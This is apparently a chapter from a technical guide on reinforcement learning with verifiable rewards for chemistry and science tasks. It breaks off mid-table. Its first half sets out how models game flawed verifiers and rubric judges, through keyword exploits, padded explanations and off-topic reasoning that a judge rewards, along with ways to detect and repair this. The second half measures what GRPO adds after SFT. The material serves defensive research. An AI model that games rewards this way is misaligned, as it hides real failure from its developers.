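Many useful scientific questions have more than one right answer, so a developer who trains on them has to assume that the verifier has flaws. Looking for these flaws before training takes little effort and can prevent a whole run from being wasted.

### Before training

A developer can start by using a short script to test strategies that need no chemistry, such as giving the same answer to every question, copying a molecule from the prompt, or choosing an option by a keyword. The developer compares each strategy's average reward with the starting model's. If a constant answer averages 0.30 and the model averages 0.25, training can push the model toward the constant answer, as in the earlier calculation of when a shortcut increases reward. These strategies can score surprisingly well. For example, a keyword rule can find the answers to one benchmark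 discussed in the next section.

The next test is to damage right answers in realistic ways and see which still pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies this to deliberately faulty verifiers. One for mathematics, which accepted the first number in a response as the answer, passed 83 per cent of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23 per cent, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. Checking for contradictory answers made no difference. The paper also tests existing software, including Math-Verify, an open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. Another program rejected all 80 faulty inputs, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so developers should count parsing failures separately.

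Some verifier errors do much more harm than others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task in which a model explains why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. The system decides from ten features of the request, such as the user's role, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and score the explanation by whether it names them. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models against flawed verifiers and logged this true score alongside the reward.

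The selection error, measured before training, is how often a verifier scored the worse of two prepared explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The model's true score was 0.73 before reinforcement learning. Two values in the last column are from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Language model as judge | 0.09 | 0.87 |
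| Misreads 15 per cent of features at random | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Credits any list of features that fixes the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The fourth verifier couldn't detect padding, so the policy learned to name eight features when only three mattered. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell. The last verifier gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps because nearly every response already stated the right decision.

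Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the loss in true score, compared with training on the exact verifier, as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps with a learning signal. In their main experiments, β was 1.81 for verifiers that tend to score answers too high and 0.77 for those that score them too low. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.6, the damage would be 0.22 for the first kind and 0.09 for the second. When they repeated the work with different software and hardware, both values of β fell by more than two-thirds, though overgenerous verifiers still did more damage. The formula is therefore better for ranking verifiers than for predicting losses. Chemists have no exact score for most tasks, but they could build test pairs from questions with recorded answers, setting the right molecule against a near copy or a padded explanation.

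In the last check before training, the developer samples a few hundred answers from the starting model and records how often they meet each requirement separately and all of them together. If the model gets the formula right 60 per cent of the time but the functional group only 8 per cent of the time, partial credit for the formula is risky, because the stalls that Shang and colleagues observed came from pairs of requirements this uneven. The sample also shows which unwanted behaviours the model already produces, though a behaviour too rare to appear in it can still spread during training.

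### What makes a gaming behaviour spread

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company planted an exploit and measured how fast a model found it. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts and earned

r = (1 − w) · V + w · H

where V is its score on the stated task, H is 1 if the text contains a secret keyword, and w is a weight. The prompt never mentioned the keyword. In the first experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different keyword in each run.

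| Keyword | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59 per cent | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81 per cent | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56 per cent | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47 per cent | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31 per cent | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16 per cent | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" appeared in about one story in 600 at the start and in 47.7 per cent of stories by step 100. Its low starting frequency delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

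The difficulty of the real task mattered too. In the next experiment, the keyword was "silver", and the text had to obey up to nine rules, such as using no commas. The rules were the same in most runs, but the scoring differed.

| Scoring of the stated task | Score on the stated task | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All nine rules required | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
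| Any one rule enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The keyword spread fastest when the stated task was hopeless and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. This fits how GRPO works. If every answer in a group gets the same score on the task, the keyword alone determines which answers score above the mean. An all-or-nothing reward on very hard questions may therefore be easier to game than partial credit if the reward also contains another term that the policy can increase.

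Attempts to block the exploit sometimes backfired. When Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter v, which excludes "silver", the keyword spread further, apparently because the rule made it harder to improve at the stated task. A prompt telling the model not to write about metals made the takeoff happen earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter model. The post gives one result per condition, so small differences may be chance. But a run can cost as little as 64 cents, so developers could repeat these tests on their own rewards.

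### During training

The training log should show exact-match accuracy on unseen questions alongside the total reward, each part of the reward, and the share of zero-advantage groups. Suppose each question gives a formula, a functional group and some measured properties, and has one recorded answer. The reward is 0.5 for the right formula, 0.25 for the right functional group and 0.25 for an exact match. Here is a made-up log for groups of four answers to unseen questions.

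| Step | Reward | Right formula | Right group | Exact match | Zero-advantage groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 75% | 32% | 18% | 17% |
| 200 | 0.53 | 88% | 22% | 14% | 31% |
| 300 | 0.55 | 95% | 18% | 12% | 44% |

The reward rose steadily, but the whole gain came from the formula, which is the easiest requirement and earns the most reward. The formula's contribution rose from 0.30 to 0.475, while the group's fell by 0.055 and the exact match's by 0.02. Among answers with the right formula, the share that were exactly right fell from a third to about an eighth. The last column shows that recovery is also getting harder, because more and more groups contain four answers that each earn 0.5 for the formula and nothing else.

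Other problems would produce different patterns. If exact match fell while the formula and group held steady, the policy might have changed its notation in a way the normalisation misses. If exact match rose on the training questions and fell only on unseen ones, the policy would probably be memorising. The fall could also be due to chance if the test set is small. With 500 questions, the drop from 20 to 12 per cent is about 3.5 times its standard error, but with 50 it is only slightly larger than the standard error.

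A chemist should then read the highest-scoring answers, and in this case might find that the model gives the same few acids in answer to many different questions. This reading takes expert time, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an automated detector that searches the training answers for gaming.

For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less probable the same answers would be without it. A shrinking gap means the model is learning to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four of their runs, the gap tracked the score from the panel of stronger judges, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing within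 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training reward kept climbing. The gap can't detect a bad rubric, because a model can learn to follow one perfectly.

### After training

The final model should be scored by both the training verifier and one that was not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also makes this comparison during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. For a synthesis planner, the second verifier could be a different reaction predictor. A chemist would be better, because a second network trained on the same reactions would probably share many of the first one's errors.

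The same training run can look like a success or a failure depending on how answers are sampled and scored. One researcher trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, rewarding it when the last number in its response was right. When answers were scored the same way and sampled at random as in training, accuracy rose from 26.5 to 32.5 per cent. When the model instead always chose the most probable next token and a language model judged the final answers, accuracy fell from 46 per cent before training to 32 per cent after.

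Another run rewarded right answers only if they appeared between the requested tags. Accuracy by that measure rose from 10 to 27 per cent, but the independent judge found a gain of just one question in 50. The model had mostly learned to use the tags, with usage rising from 42 to 89 per cent. Each reward had only one run and the final test had only 50 questions, so the ranking of the rewards is unreliable. The lesson is to choose one test method before training and use it on the model both before and after.

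### Choosing a repair

Once the developer can see from the log which part of the reward the policy is gaming, they can change how the parts combine. The main repairs differ in how they handle groups of answers that are all wrong or all right.

| Repair | Signal when all answers are wrong | Signal when all are right | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply requirements | None | None | Almost none |
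| Pay extras only to right answers | None | From the extras | Almost none |
| Keep learned scores inside bands (HERO) | From the learned scores | From the learned scores | A reward model scores every answer |
| Normalise answer and reasoning separately (PAPO) | None | From the judged reasoning | A judge reads every right answer |
| Move from partial to binary reward | From partial credit, until the switch | None | Deciding when to switch |

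#### Multiplying requirements

In the made-up log, an answer with the right formula and nothing else earns 0.5. Multiplying the scores for each part instead of adding them, as ether0's reward did with format and accuracy, would reduce this to 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, where points for easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. It groups criteria that must all hold and scores each group as a single item. If naming a catalyst and explaining how it works were grouped, a response would earn points only for doing both. Scores for criteria outside the group would still be added.

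*Right in the Right Way* (2026) directly compares multiplying a verifier's result by a discriminator's score with adding the two. The discriminator is a model that judges whether an answer resembles human examples. On a programming task with an easy exploit, a policy could still earn reward for using the exploit when the terms were added, but the reward fell to zero when they were multiplied and the discriminator detected the exploit. On a bug-fixing task, the two methods worked about equally well. Multiplication requires no extra computation, but it makes rewards rarer early in training.

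#### Paying extras only to right answers

Developers often want correct answers that are also short or well supported. Suppose a careful solution is right 90 per cent of the time but never short, while a guess is always short but never right. If each property earns one point, the guess earns 1 and the careful solution earns 0.9 on average. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified version of GRPO, that any rule that treats two such rewards alike drives the policy to the easier one. This happens even if the policy initially produces careful solutions more often than guesses.

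Their repair gives the extra reward only when the answer is right. With a reward for brevity, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 58.1 per cent of test problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0 per cent when the brevity and correctness rewards were added together. Its responses were also 44 per cent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity instead only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another.

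Ether0's late bonus for avoiding unwanted chemical groups followed the same rule, and Verma adopted the rule after behaviour rewards had lowered the search agent's accuracy. The rule is probably the best first repair when the policy already gets a fair share of questions right, but it doesn't help when every answer in a sampled group is wrong.

#### Keeping learned scores inside bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, wanted a learning signal from those groups too. Their method, HERO, combines a rule-based verifier with a learned reward model. On hard-to-check answers, the best rule-based verifier they tested accepted 68 per cent of right answers and no wrong ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 92 per cent of right answers but also 46 per cent of wrong ones.

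HERO lets the reward model rank answers only within the verifier's two classes. It rescales the scores in each class to a number z between 0 and 1, and the reward is

−α + 2αz for a rejected answer, and 1 − β + 2βz for an accepted one

With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer always earns less than an accepted one, whatever its reward model score.

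Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Tests with easily checked answers | Tests with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

A plain weighted sum of the two rewards reached at most 58.7 per cent on the easily checked tests, so the bands matter. When the training problems had hard-to-check answers, HERO's lead over the reward model alone shrank to less than three points on both kinds of test. But training on such problems with the reward model alone raised the average reward from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75 per cent to almost zero.

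The bands protect less than they seem to. If every answer in a group is rejected, GRPO scales up the tiny differences between their rewards, as it does with nearly equal similarity scores. The reward model alone then determines what the policy learns, as in the run that collapsed. HERO may avoid the collapse because mixed groups keep pulling the policy back toward correct answers, but on very hard questions few groups are mixed. The evidence comes only from mathematics, and a chemist would first need a reward model that can rank wrong molecules sensibly.

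#### Normalising answers and reasoning separately

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward good reasoning without letting the policy game the judge. Their judge, a language model with 20 billion parameters, scores a solution's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. They first used this score as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0 per cent by step 300. The responses then grew much longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps as the reward reached its maximum of 1.0.

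The answers showed what had gone wrong. On one hard number-theory problem, all three sampled responses began sensibly, then drifted into the same unrelated exercise about two vectors and solved that instead. The judge evidently gave them high marks because the solution was tidy, even though it solved the wrong problem.

PAPO calculates two advantages and adds them. One compares the right-or-wrong rewards of all answers in the group, as GRPO usually does. The other compares reasoning scores among the right answers only, so a wrong answer can't gain from a high reasoning score. Suppose three of four answers are right and have reasoning scores of 1, 1 and 0.5. The answer scoring 0.5 gets +0.58 for its result and −1.41 for its reasoning, a total of −0.84. Multiplying the two scores and normalising once would give it −0.30.

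| Reward | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|
| Right answer only | 46.3 per cent |
| Right answer multiplied by reasoning score | 46.7 per cent |
| PAPO | 51.3 per cent |

Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat training on answers alone in 28 of 30 comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 47.0 to 55.0 per cent but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's from 38.8 to 36.3 per cent. Replacing the reasoning scores with random numbers made results worse than plain GRPO, so the gain depends on what the judge measures.

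Tan and colleagues attribute much of the gain to groups in which every answer is right, where plain GRPO gives no training signal. By the end of training, 69 per cent of plain GRPO's samples had zero advantage, compared with about 44 per cent of PAPO's. But in those groups, multiplying the scores gives exactly the same advantages as PAPO. PAPO's lead over multiplication therefore probably comes from groups with both right and wrong answers, where it puts more weight on reasoning. That extra weight also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, since one unfair mark can make a right answer less likely.

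#### Moving from partial to binary reward

Partial credit can help a policy get started and then be removed, as in ether0's training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives some idea of when a binary reward, given only for complete success, is enough. With this reward, a video model's success rate on mazes rose from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent over 1,000 steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting matching dots, it went from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. These figures don't cover starting success rates between 2.4 and 66.1 per cent.

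A developer can narrow that range by counting how many groups contain both fully correct answers and answers that fall short. In the made-up log, the policy started at 20 per cent exact match. If all the questions were equally hard, 59 per cent of its groups of four answers would have been mixed at that point. The developer could have used a binary reward from the first step, so the formula credit that the policy later gamed was never needed.

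## Measuring what reinforcement learning adds after supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can add very little even when the training run shows no sign of gaming. A model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning usually ends up far better than its base model, but nearly all of the improvement may come from SFT. To find out, a developer has to test the model between the two stages.

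### Designing the comparison

The improvement over the base model has two parts:

final − base = (SFT − base) + (final − SFT)

The gain from reinforcement learning should be measured against the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Leung and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on their questions about inorganic crystals, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning (GRPO). Accuracy on one test set rose from 1.1 to 65.2 per cent. SFT accounted for 43.8 points of that gain, mainly because it taught the model to give an answer before running out of space, and GRPO added the other 20.3. Comparing the final model only with the base model would credit GRPO with the whole gain.

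Some studies apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model and compare the result with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This comparison helps a developer who can run only one of the two methods. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds after SFT, because a base model may almost never sample a right answer, while an SFT model may do so often.

For a fair comparison, the SFT model and the final model should answer the same questions with the same prompt, length limit and sampling settings. The developer should not have used those questions for training, choosing a checkpoint or adjusting the reward. The training data should match as well. If SFT uses 10,000 questions and reinforcement learning uses another 10,000, the final model has trained on twice as many, which could explain part of its lead. A good control is a third model that gets a second round of SFT on the questions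 used for reinforcement learning.

Matching the compute is harder, because reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers. One option is to have the SFT model generate answers too, fine-tune it on the correct ones, and continue until it has used as many processor-hours as reinforcement learning. None of the studies below includes this control.

The gain also needs a confidence interval. Suppose the SFT model answers 100 of 200 test questions correctly and the final model answers 112. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about −4 to +16 points for the 6-point gain. But both models answered the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. If 20 answers went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, the interval narrows to about 1 to 11 points. Neither interval accounts for random variation between training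 runs, which a developer can measure only by repeating the training with different random seeds.

### When examples teach nearly everything

Sagtani and Garg (2026) designed a study around this comparison in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They tested models on diagnosing faults in AI model training rather than on a science. Each of their 1,877 synthetic tasks contains a faulty configuration, performance summaries and log extracts. The model has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part separately and gives partial credit. They used 1,200 tasks for training and the rest for three test sets: 200 hard tasks, 236 ordinary ones, and 241 "shifted" ones with wording and variants absent from training.

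An early version of the benchmark leaked its answers through metadata in the prompt, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg removed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296. If they had missed the leak, SFT would probably have taught the model the same shortcut, and GRPO would have had nothing to improve.

The study began with a small pilot on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. One pass of SFT over 1,200 correct answers raised the score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO from the base model reached only 0.314. The researchers had planned to compare the two methods, but after this result they decided to measure what GRPO adds after SFT. Before the main run, they wrote down the new tests and how they would describe each possible result. They had not yet used the shifted tasks, so those tasks could serve as a clean test.

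The main run had two passes of SFT followed by 60 steps of GRPO, with 16 tasks per step and 8 answers per task. A separate run applied 60 steps of GRPO to the base model. The table gives the average reward.

| Training | Hard tasks | Shifted tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.361 |

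Sagtani and Garg calculated intervals for the tasks where they most expected GRPO to help, which involve a calculation or several interacting faults. If a point is 0.01 of reward, GRPO added 0.22 points on the hard tasks of this kind (95 per cent interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the shifted ones (0.02 to 0.68). The full training sequence gained 51.8 points over the base model on the shifted tasks, and SFT alone supplied 51.5 of them. For comparison, the second pass of SFT added about 4 points on the hard tasks.

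GRPO added little, although SFT had left room for improvement. After SFT, the average score on the hard tasks was 17.2 points below the maximum, and GRPO closed only 1 to 2 per cent of that gap. It changed the score on 17 of the 200 hard tasks. In the weakest category, it raised the score from 0.583 to 0.589.

#### Errors that repeat in every answer

Sagtani and Garg suggest that SFT left errors that were the same in every sample. Suppose a task has four parts and the model always gets the same one wrong. All eight answers in a group then earn 0.75, so GRPO can't correct the error. On the hard tasks that the SFT model had not mastered, its three test answers earned identical scores in 95 of 160 cases. Sagtani and Garg predict that GRPO would help more where errors vary between attempts, but have not tested this.

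The hypothesis probably explains part of the result. But on the other 65 tasks, three answers were enough to produce different scores, and groups of eight should differ more often. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also turn small differences into sizeable advantages. The policy therefore had a training signal, and the shortness of the run may matter as much as the repeated errors. The run sampled 7,680 answers, compared with about 58,000 in the study of inorganic crystals. Identical scores also don't prove identical errors, because two answers can miss different parts and receive the same credit.

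Several features of the study limit how far its result applies to science. The task generator supplied perfect examples, which few scientific fields have. The study used one small model and one training run per method, so the intervals cover variation between tasks but not between runs. The interval for the gain on shifted tasks has a lower limit of 0.02 points, so the gain could easily disappear in a second run. The outcome is a partial-credit score, so a change in the average doesn't show whether the model solved more tasks completely. But the study cost $8.69 in computing, so other researchers could repeat it with more seeds and longer runs.

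### When examples leave more to learn

GRPO added much more in Leung and colleagues' study of crystals. For each of 7,287 training questions, DeepSeek-R1 was given the right answer, but not the computed property values, and wrote an explanation. After filtering, 7,130 explanations remained for SFT. The SFT model was then trained with GRPO for one pass over all 7,287 questions, with eight sampled answers per question and an exact-match reward.

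Leung and colleagues used three test sets. The first contains new crystals from structure families that appear in training. The second contains crystals from three families that they kept out of training. The third contains questions about band gaps in groups of crystals for which the training questions covered only formation energy. They counted a question as right if the model answered most of its versions correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95 per cent intervals for the final model.

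| Test set | Questions | SFT | SFT with a vote over eight answers | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crystals in familiar families | 89 | 44.9 | 50.6 | 65.2 (54.8 to 74.3) |
| New families | 282 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 71.6 (66.1 to 76.6) |
| Band gap instead of formation energy | 510 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 60.0 (55.7 to 64.2) |

Treating the scores before and after GRPO as independent gives intervals for the gain of roughly 6 to 35 points in the first row, 16 to 32 in the second and 4 to 16 in the third. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain any of the three gains. The gain on new families is good evidence that the model learned something that applies beyond the training crystals. Less of what it learned carried over to band gaps, which depend on how electrons behave in the crystal as well as on the size and charge of the ions.

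The voting column shows the SFT model's results when a developer samples eight answers and takes the most common one, which requires no further training. This adds between 2 and 6 points, far less than GRPO. Leung and colleagues also found that GRPO made the model more consistent when the same question appeared with different wrong options. Before GRPO, the share of questions the model got right in at least one version was 24.0 points higher than the share it got right in every version. GRPO cut this gap to 14.3 points. They obtained similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same settings.

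The main missing comparison is with a model that received more SFT instead of GRPO. Another pass over the explanations might have helped, though probably not by 20 points. The explanations may also have been a poor guide to choosing an answer. DeepSeek-R1 already had the correct element when it wrote them, so a model that imitates them may learn to argue for one option without properly comparing it with the others. GRPO rewards only the choice, so it could correct this weakness. This is a guess, but it would help explain why SFT left much more room for improvement here than in fault diagnosis.

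#### Examples that don't contain the goal

The largest gain comes from *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, which describes a 4-billion-parameter model called LLMol. One task is to generate molecules with a logP between −2.5 and −2.0. LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water, and values this low are rare among the drug-like molecules in the training data. Reinforcement learning raised the share of the model's molecules in this range from 0.46 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 46.91 per cent, and the molecules remained about as varied as before.

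The reward gives partial credit to near misses. At a success rate of 0.46 per cent, only about 4 per cent of groups of eight would contain at least one molecule in the target range, so partial credit probably provided much of the early training signal. It doesn't inflate the result, because the success rate counts only molecules inside the range.

But SFT had little chance to succeed. It taught the model to write typical molecules from the ZINC250K database, where 0.44 per cent lie in the target range, and almost exactly the same share of the model's molecules did. The database sample had more than 200,000 molecules, so about 900 should have met the target. Fine-tuning on those 900 would have been a much stronger test of SFT, but the paper doesn't report doing this. The paper also says that LLMol beat all earlier methods, although its table lists an earlier method with a success rate of 85.5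 per cent. That method's molecules were much less varied.

Results on two other goals show how much the apparent gain from reinforcement learning depends on the measure. The SFT model's best score for drug-likeness (QED) was already 0.948, about the highest possible, so reinforcement learning could not improve it. On penalised logP, which subtracts points for molecules that are hard to make, the best score rose from 4.86 to 31.12. However, a model can raise this score simply by writing longer carbon chains. The reward uses a logarithm to discourage that, and all of LLMol's molecules had limited length, but a large increase is still weak evidence that they would be useful.

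#### What ether0's results can show

Narayanan and colleagues tested ether0 after each stage of training. Accuracy was often very low after the first round of supervised fine-tuning. Training the specialist models with GRPO then raised it significantly on every task. Merging the specialists preserved most of their ability, though performance fell on solubility editing and the functional-group task. The final GRPO run reversed these losses, and the finished model matched or exceeded the specialist on each task.

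The finished model, ether0, also had the highest accuracy on every task that required writing a molecule or reaction, ahead of general models such as OpenAI's o1, models built for chemistry, and four human contractors who could use drawing software but not search for answers. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1 per cent, slightly below o1's 52.2. When each prompt included one solved example, it overtook all the general models in the comparison.

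These results show that the whole training sequence worked, but they don't measure what GRPO adds to good SFT. The first SFT was only meant to prepare the model for GRPO, and many of its examples had wrong answers. GRPO then trained the model on hundreds of thousands of problems. Almost any training on the right answers would have improved on the model from the first SFT. The missing control is the same base model after SFT on the recorded answers.

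Reaction prediction offers something close to this control. The Molecular Transformer, which also helps to grade ether0's syntheses, had supervised training on nearly 480,000 recorded reactions. It scored 64.1 per cent, while ether0 scored 70 per cent after training on only 46,000. When Narayanan and colleagues retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's own data, about 60,000 reactions, it never exceeded 30 per cent, a level ether0 passed after training on a tenth of the data.

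Ether0 made impressive use of limited data, but this comparison doesn't test SFT against reinforcement learning. Ether0 has 24 billion parameters and had already been trained on a great deal of general text, probably including chemistry, before it saw any of these reactions, while the retrained Molecular Transformer started from scratch. Ether0 also used far more compute per reaction, because it sampled several reasoned answers each time. An SFT version of the same base model might have beaten the Molecular Transformer too.

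In another experiment, Narayanan and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by training a second model on the specialists' correct answers with the reasoning removed and the other settings unchanged. The benefit of reasoning was large for molecular formulas and functional groups, modest for translating names and predicting reactions, and unclear for solubility editing and completing SMILES. Both models learned from answers that GRPO had helped to find, so the comparison does not measure what GRPO adds.

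### More examples or reinforcement learning

In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the control that most other studies lack. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on a large set of questions from science, mathematics and other subjects. Another Qwen model of the same size, that had already been trained further, wrote the SFT answers and rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. During reinforcement learning, a language model judged the answers and gave a binary reward.

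In their preferred method, the model learns the easier questions by SFT and the harder ones, rated 4 or 5, by GRPO. In the control, it learns both sets by SFT, in the same order. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average covers GPQA-Diamond, two broader sets of exam questions, and BBEH, a set of difficult puzzles that test general reasoning.

| Training | Average of four tests | GPQA-Diamond | BBEH |
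|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 26.5 | 8.1 |
| GRPO only | 37.6 | 42.9 | 12.2 |
| SFT only | 41.8 | 46.8 | 13.5 |
| SFT, then SFT on hard questions | 41.4 | 45.6 | 13.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO on random questions | 42.9 | 47.8 | 15.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO on hard questions | 43.8 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

GRPO alone raised the base model's average score by 9.7 points, and SFT alone raised it by 13.9. After SFT, training on the hard questions with GRPO gave a score 2.4 points higher than training on them with more SFT. With a second training set, the average was 37.7 per cent after SFT alone and 39.6 after SFT and GRPO, a similar gain. The benefit is small but appears with both training sets, and the comparison with further SFT suggests that the model learned something from the hard questions through GRPO that it did not learn through SFT.

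Hu and colleagues don't report confidence intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain over SFT alone is equivalent to about six of the 198 questions. On MMLU-Pro, one of the broader exams, accuracy fell slightly, from 68.6 to 68.4 per cent. The questions used for GRPO also complicate the result. Mathematics made up about 78 per cent of those rated 4 and 96 per cent of those rated 5, so the model mostly practised mathematics. That may be why scores improved more in relative terms on the puzzles than on the exams, which depend more on factual knowledge.

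The SFT examples also depend on earlier reinforcement learning. In the study of crystals, and for ether0's first SFT, they came from DeepSeek-R1, which owes much of its reasoning ability to GRPO. When a small model imitates R1, the comparison counts the benefit as an effect of SFT, even though it depends on reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done.

### Larger systems and longer projects

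Reinforcement learning might also help a model handle problems unlike its training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, Ip, Myers and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the measurements that a quantum circuit produces. The model must track 2ⁿ numbers for a circuit with n qubits (quantum bits), so each added qubit doubles the work. The training circuits had one to five qubits, and the hardest test circuits had six or seven. The table shows the overlap between the predicted and true sets of most likely measurements, scored so that 1 is perfect. "Rotation circuits" also contain gates that turn a qubit's state by a given angle.

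| Model | Simple circuits, 1–5 qubits | Simple circuits, 6–7 qubits | Rotation circuits, 1–5 qubits | Rotation circuits, 6–7 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.724 | 0.428 |
| SFT | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.084 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.967 | 0.045 | 0.918 | 0.265 |

Ip and colleagues conclude that GRPO trades some accuracy on familiar circuits for better results on larger ones. But the untrained model did better on the larger circuits than both the SFT and GRPO models, so GRPO at best reduced the decline caused by training. In one example with six qubits, both trained models tracked 32 numbers instead of 64, but the GRPO model wrote its final measurements with six digits, while the SFT model wrote five. The reward required the right number of digits, so part of GRPO's advantage may come from learning that rule.

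The two models also had different SFT data. One learned only from circuits, while the model that later received GRPO learned from 50,000 circuits, 50,000 mathematics problems and 50,000 programming problems. Ip and colleagues chose this mixture because SFT on circuits alone had made the model's answers almost identical, which would have left GRPO with nothing to compare. Their observation supports Sagtani and Garg's hypothesis, but because the training data differed, either the mixture or GRPO could be responsible for the results on larger circuits.

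They also compared the mixed SFT model with the same model after GRPO, which is a fairer test. GRPO made the model's predictions more accurate. On rotation circuits, much of the improvement came from shorter answers, because the mathematics and programming examples had taught the model to write so much that it often ran out of space. Better simulation of circuits may account for only a small part of the gain.

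Longer scientific projects are harder to test. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a 320-billion-parameter model that the company trained with reinforcement learning on research tasks written by physicists. The model works as an agent on a computer, and programs test its results. The company started from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model that had already finished training.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash |
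|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics, physics research projects | 1.5 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks across the sciences | 4.8 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level questions | 89.5 per cent | 89.8 per cent |

The 7.1 per cent score on FrontierPhysics represents 4 of 56 projects, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 17 per cent. The first two scores for GLM-5.3-Flash come from another organisation, Artificial Analysis. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Artificial Analysis used different agent software and allowed 8 hours per task, while BenchFlow allowed 24, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. BenchFlow ran both models the same way on GPQA-Diamond, and their scores differed by less than one question, but short exam questions are a poor test of research skill.

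BenchFlow also ran GLM-5.3-Flash itself on Terminal-Bench-Science. Feynman-0 Flash solved six tasks that GLM-5.3-Flash did not solve in that run, five of them outside physics. This suggests that the training carried over to other sciences, but six tasks are too few to establish it. BenchFlow doesn't report results for a version fine-tuned on the physicists' solutions, so it is unclear whether that would have helped as much.

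### Which conditions go with large gains

In the table below, gains are in percentage points of accuracy unless stated otherwise.

| Domain | Starting point | Reward | Gain over SFT | Was the comparison matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | 3 billion parameters, SFT on perfect answers | Partial credit | 0.2 to 0.3 points of reward | Same training tasks, one run |
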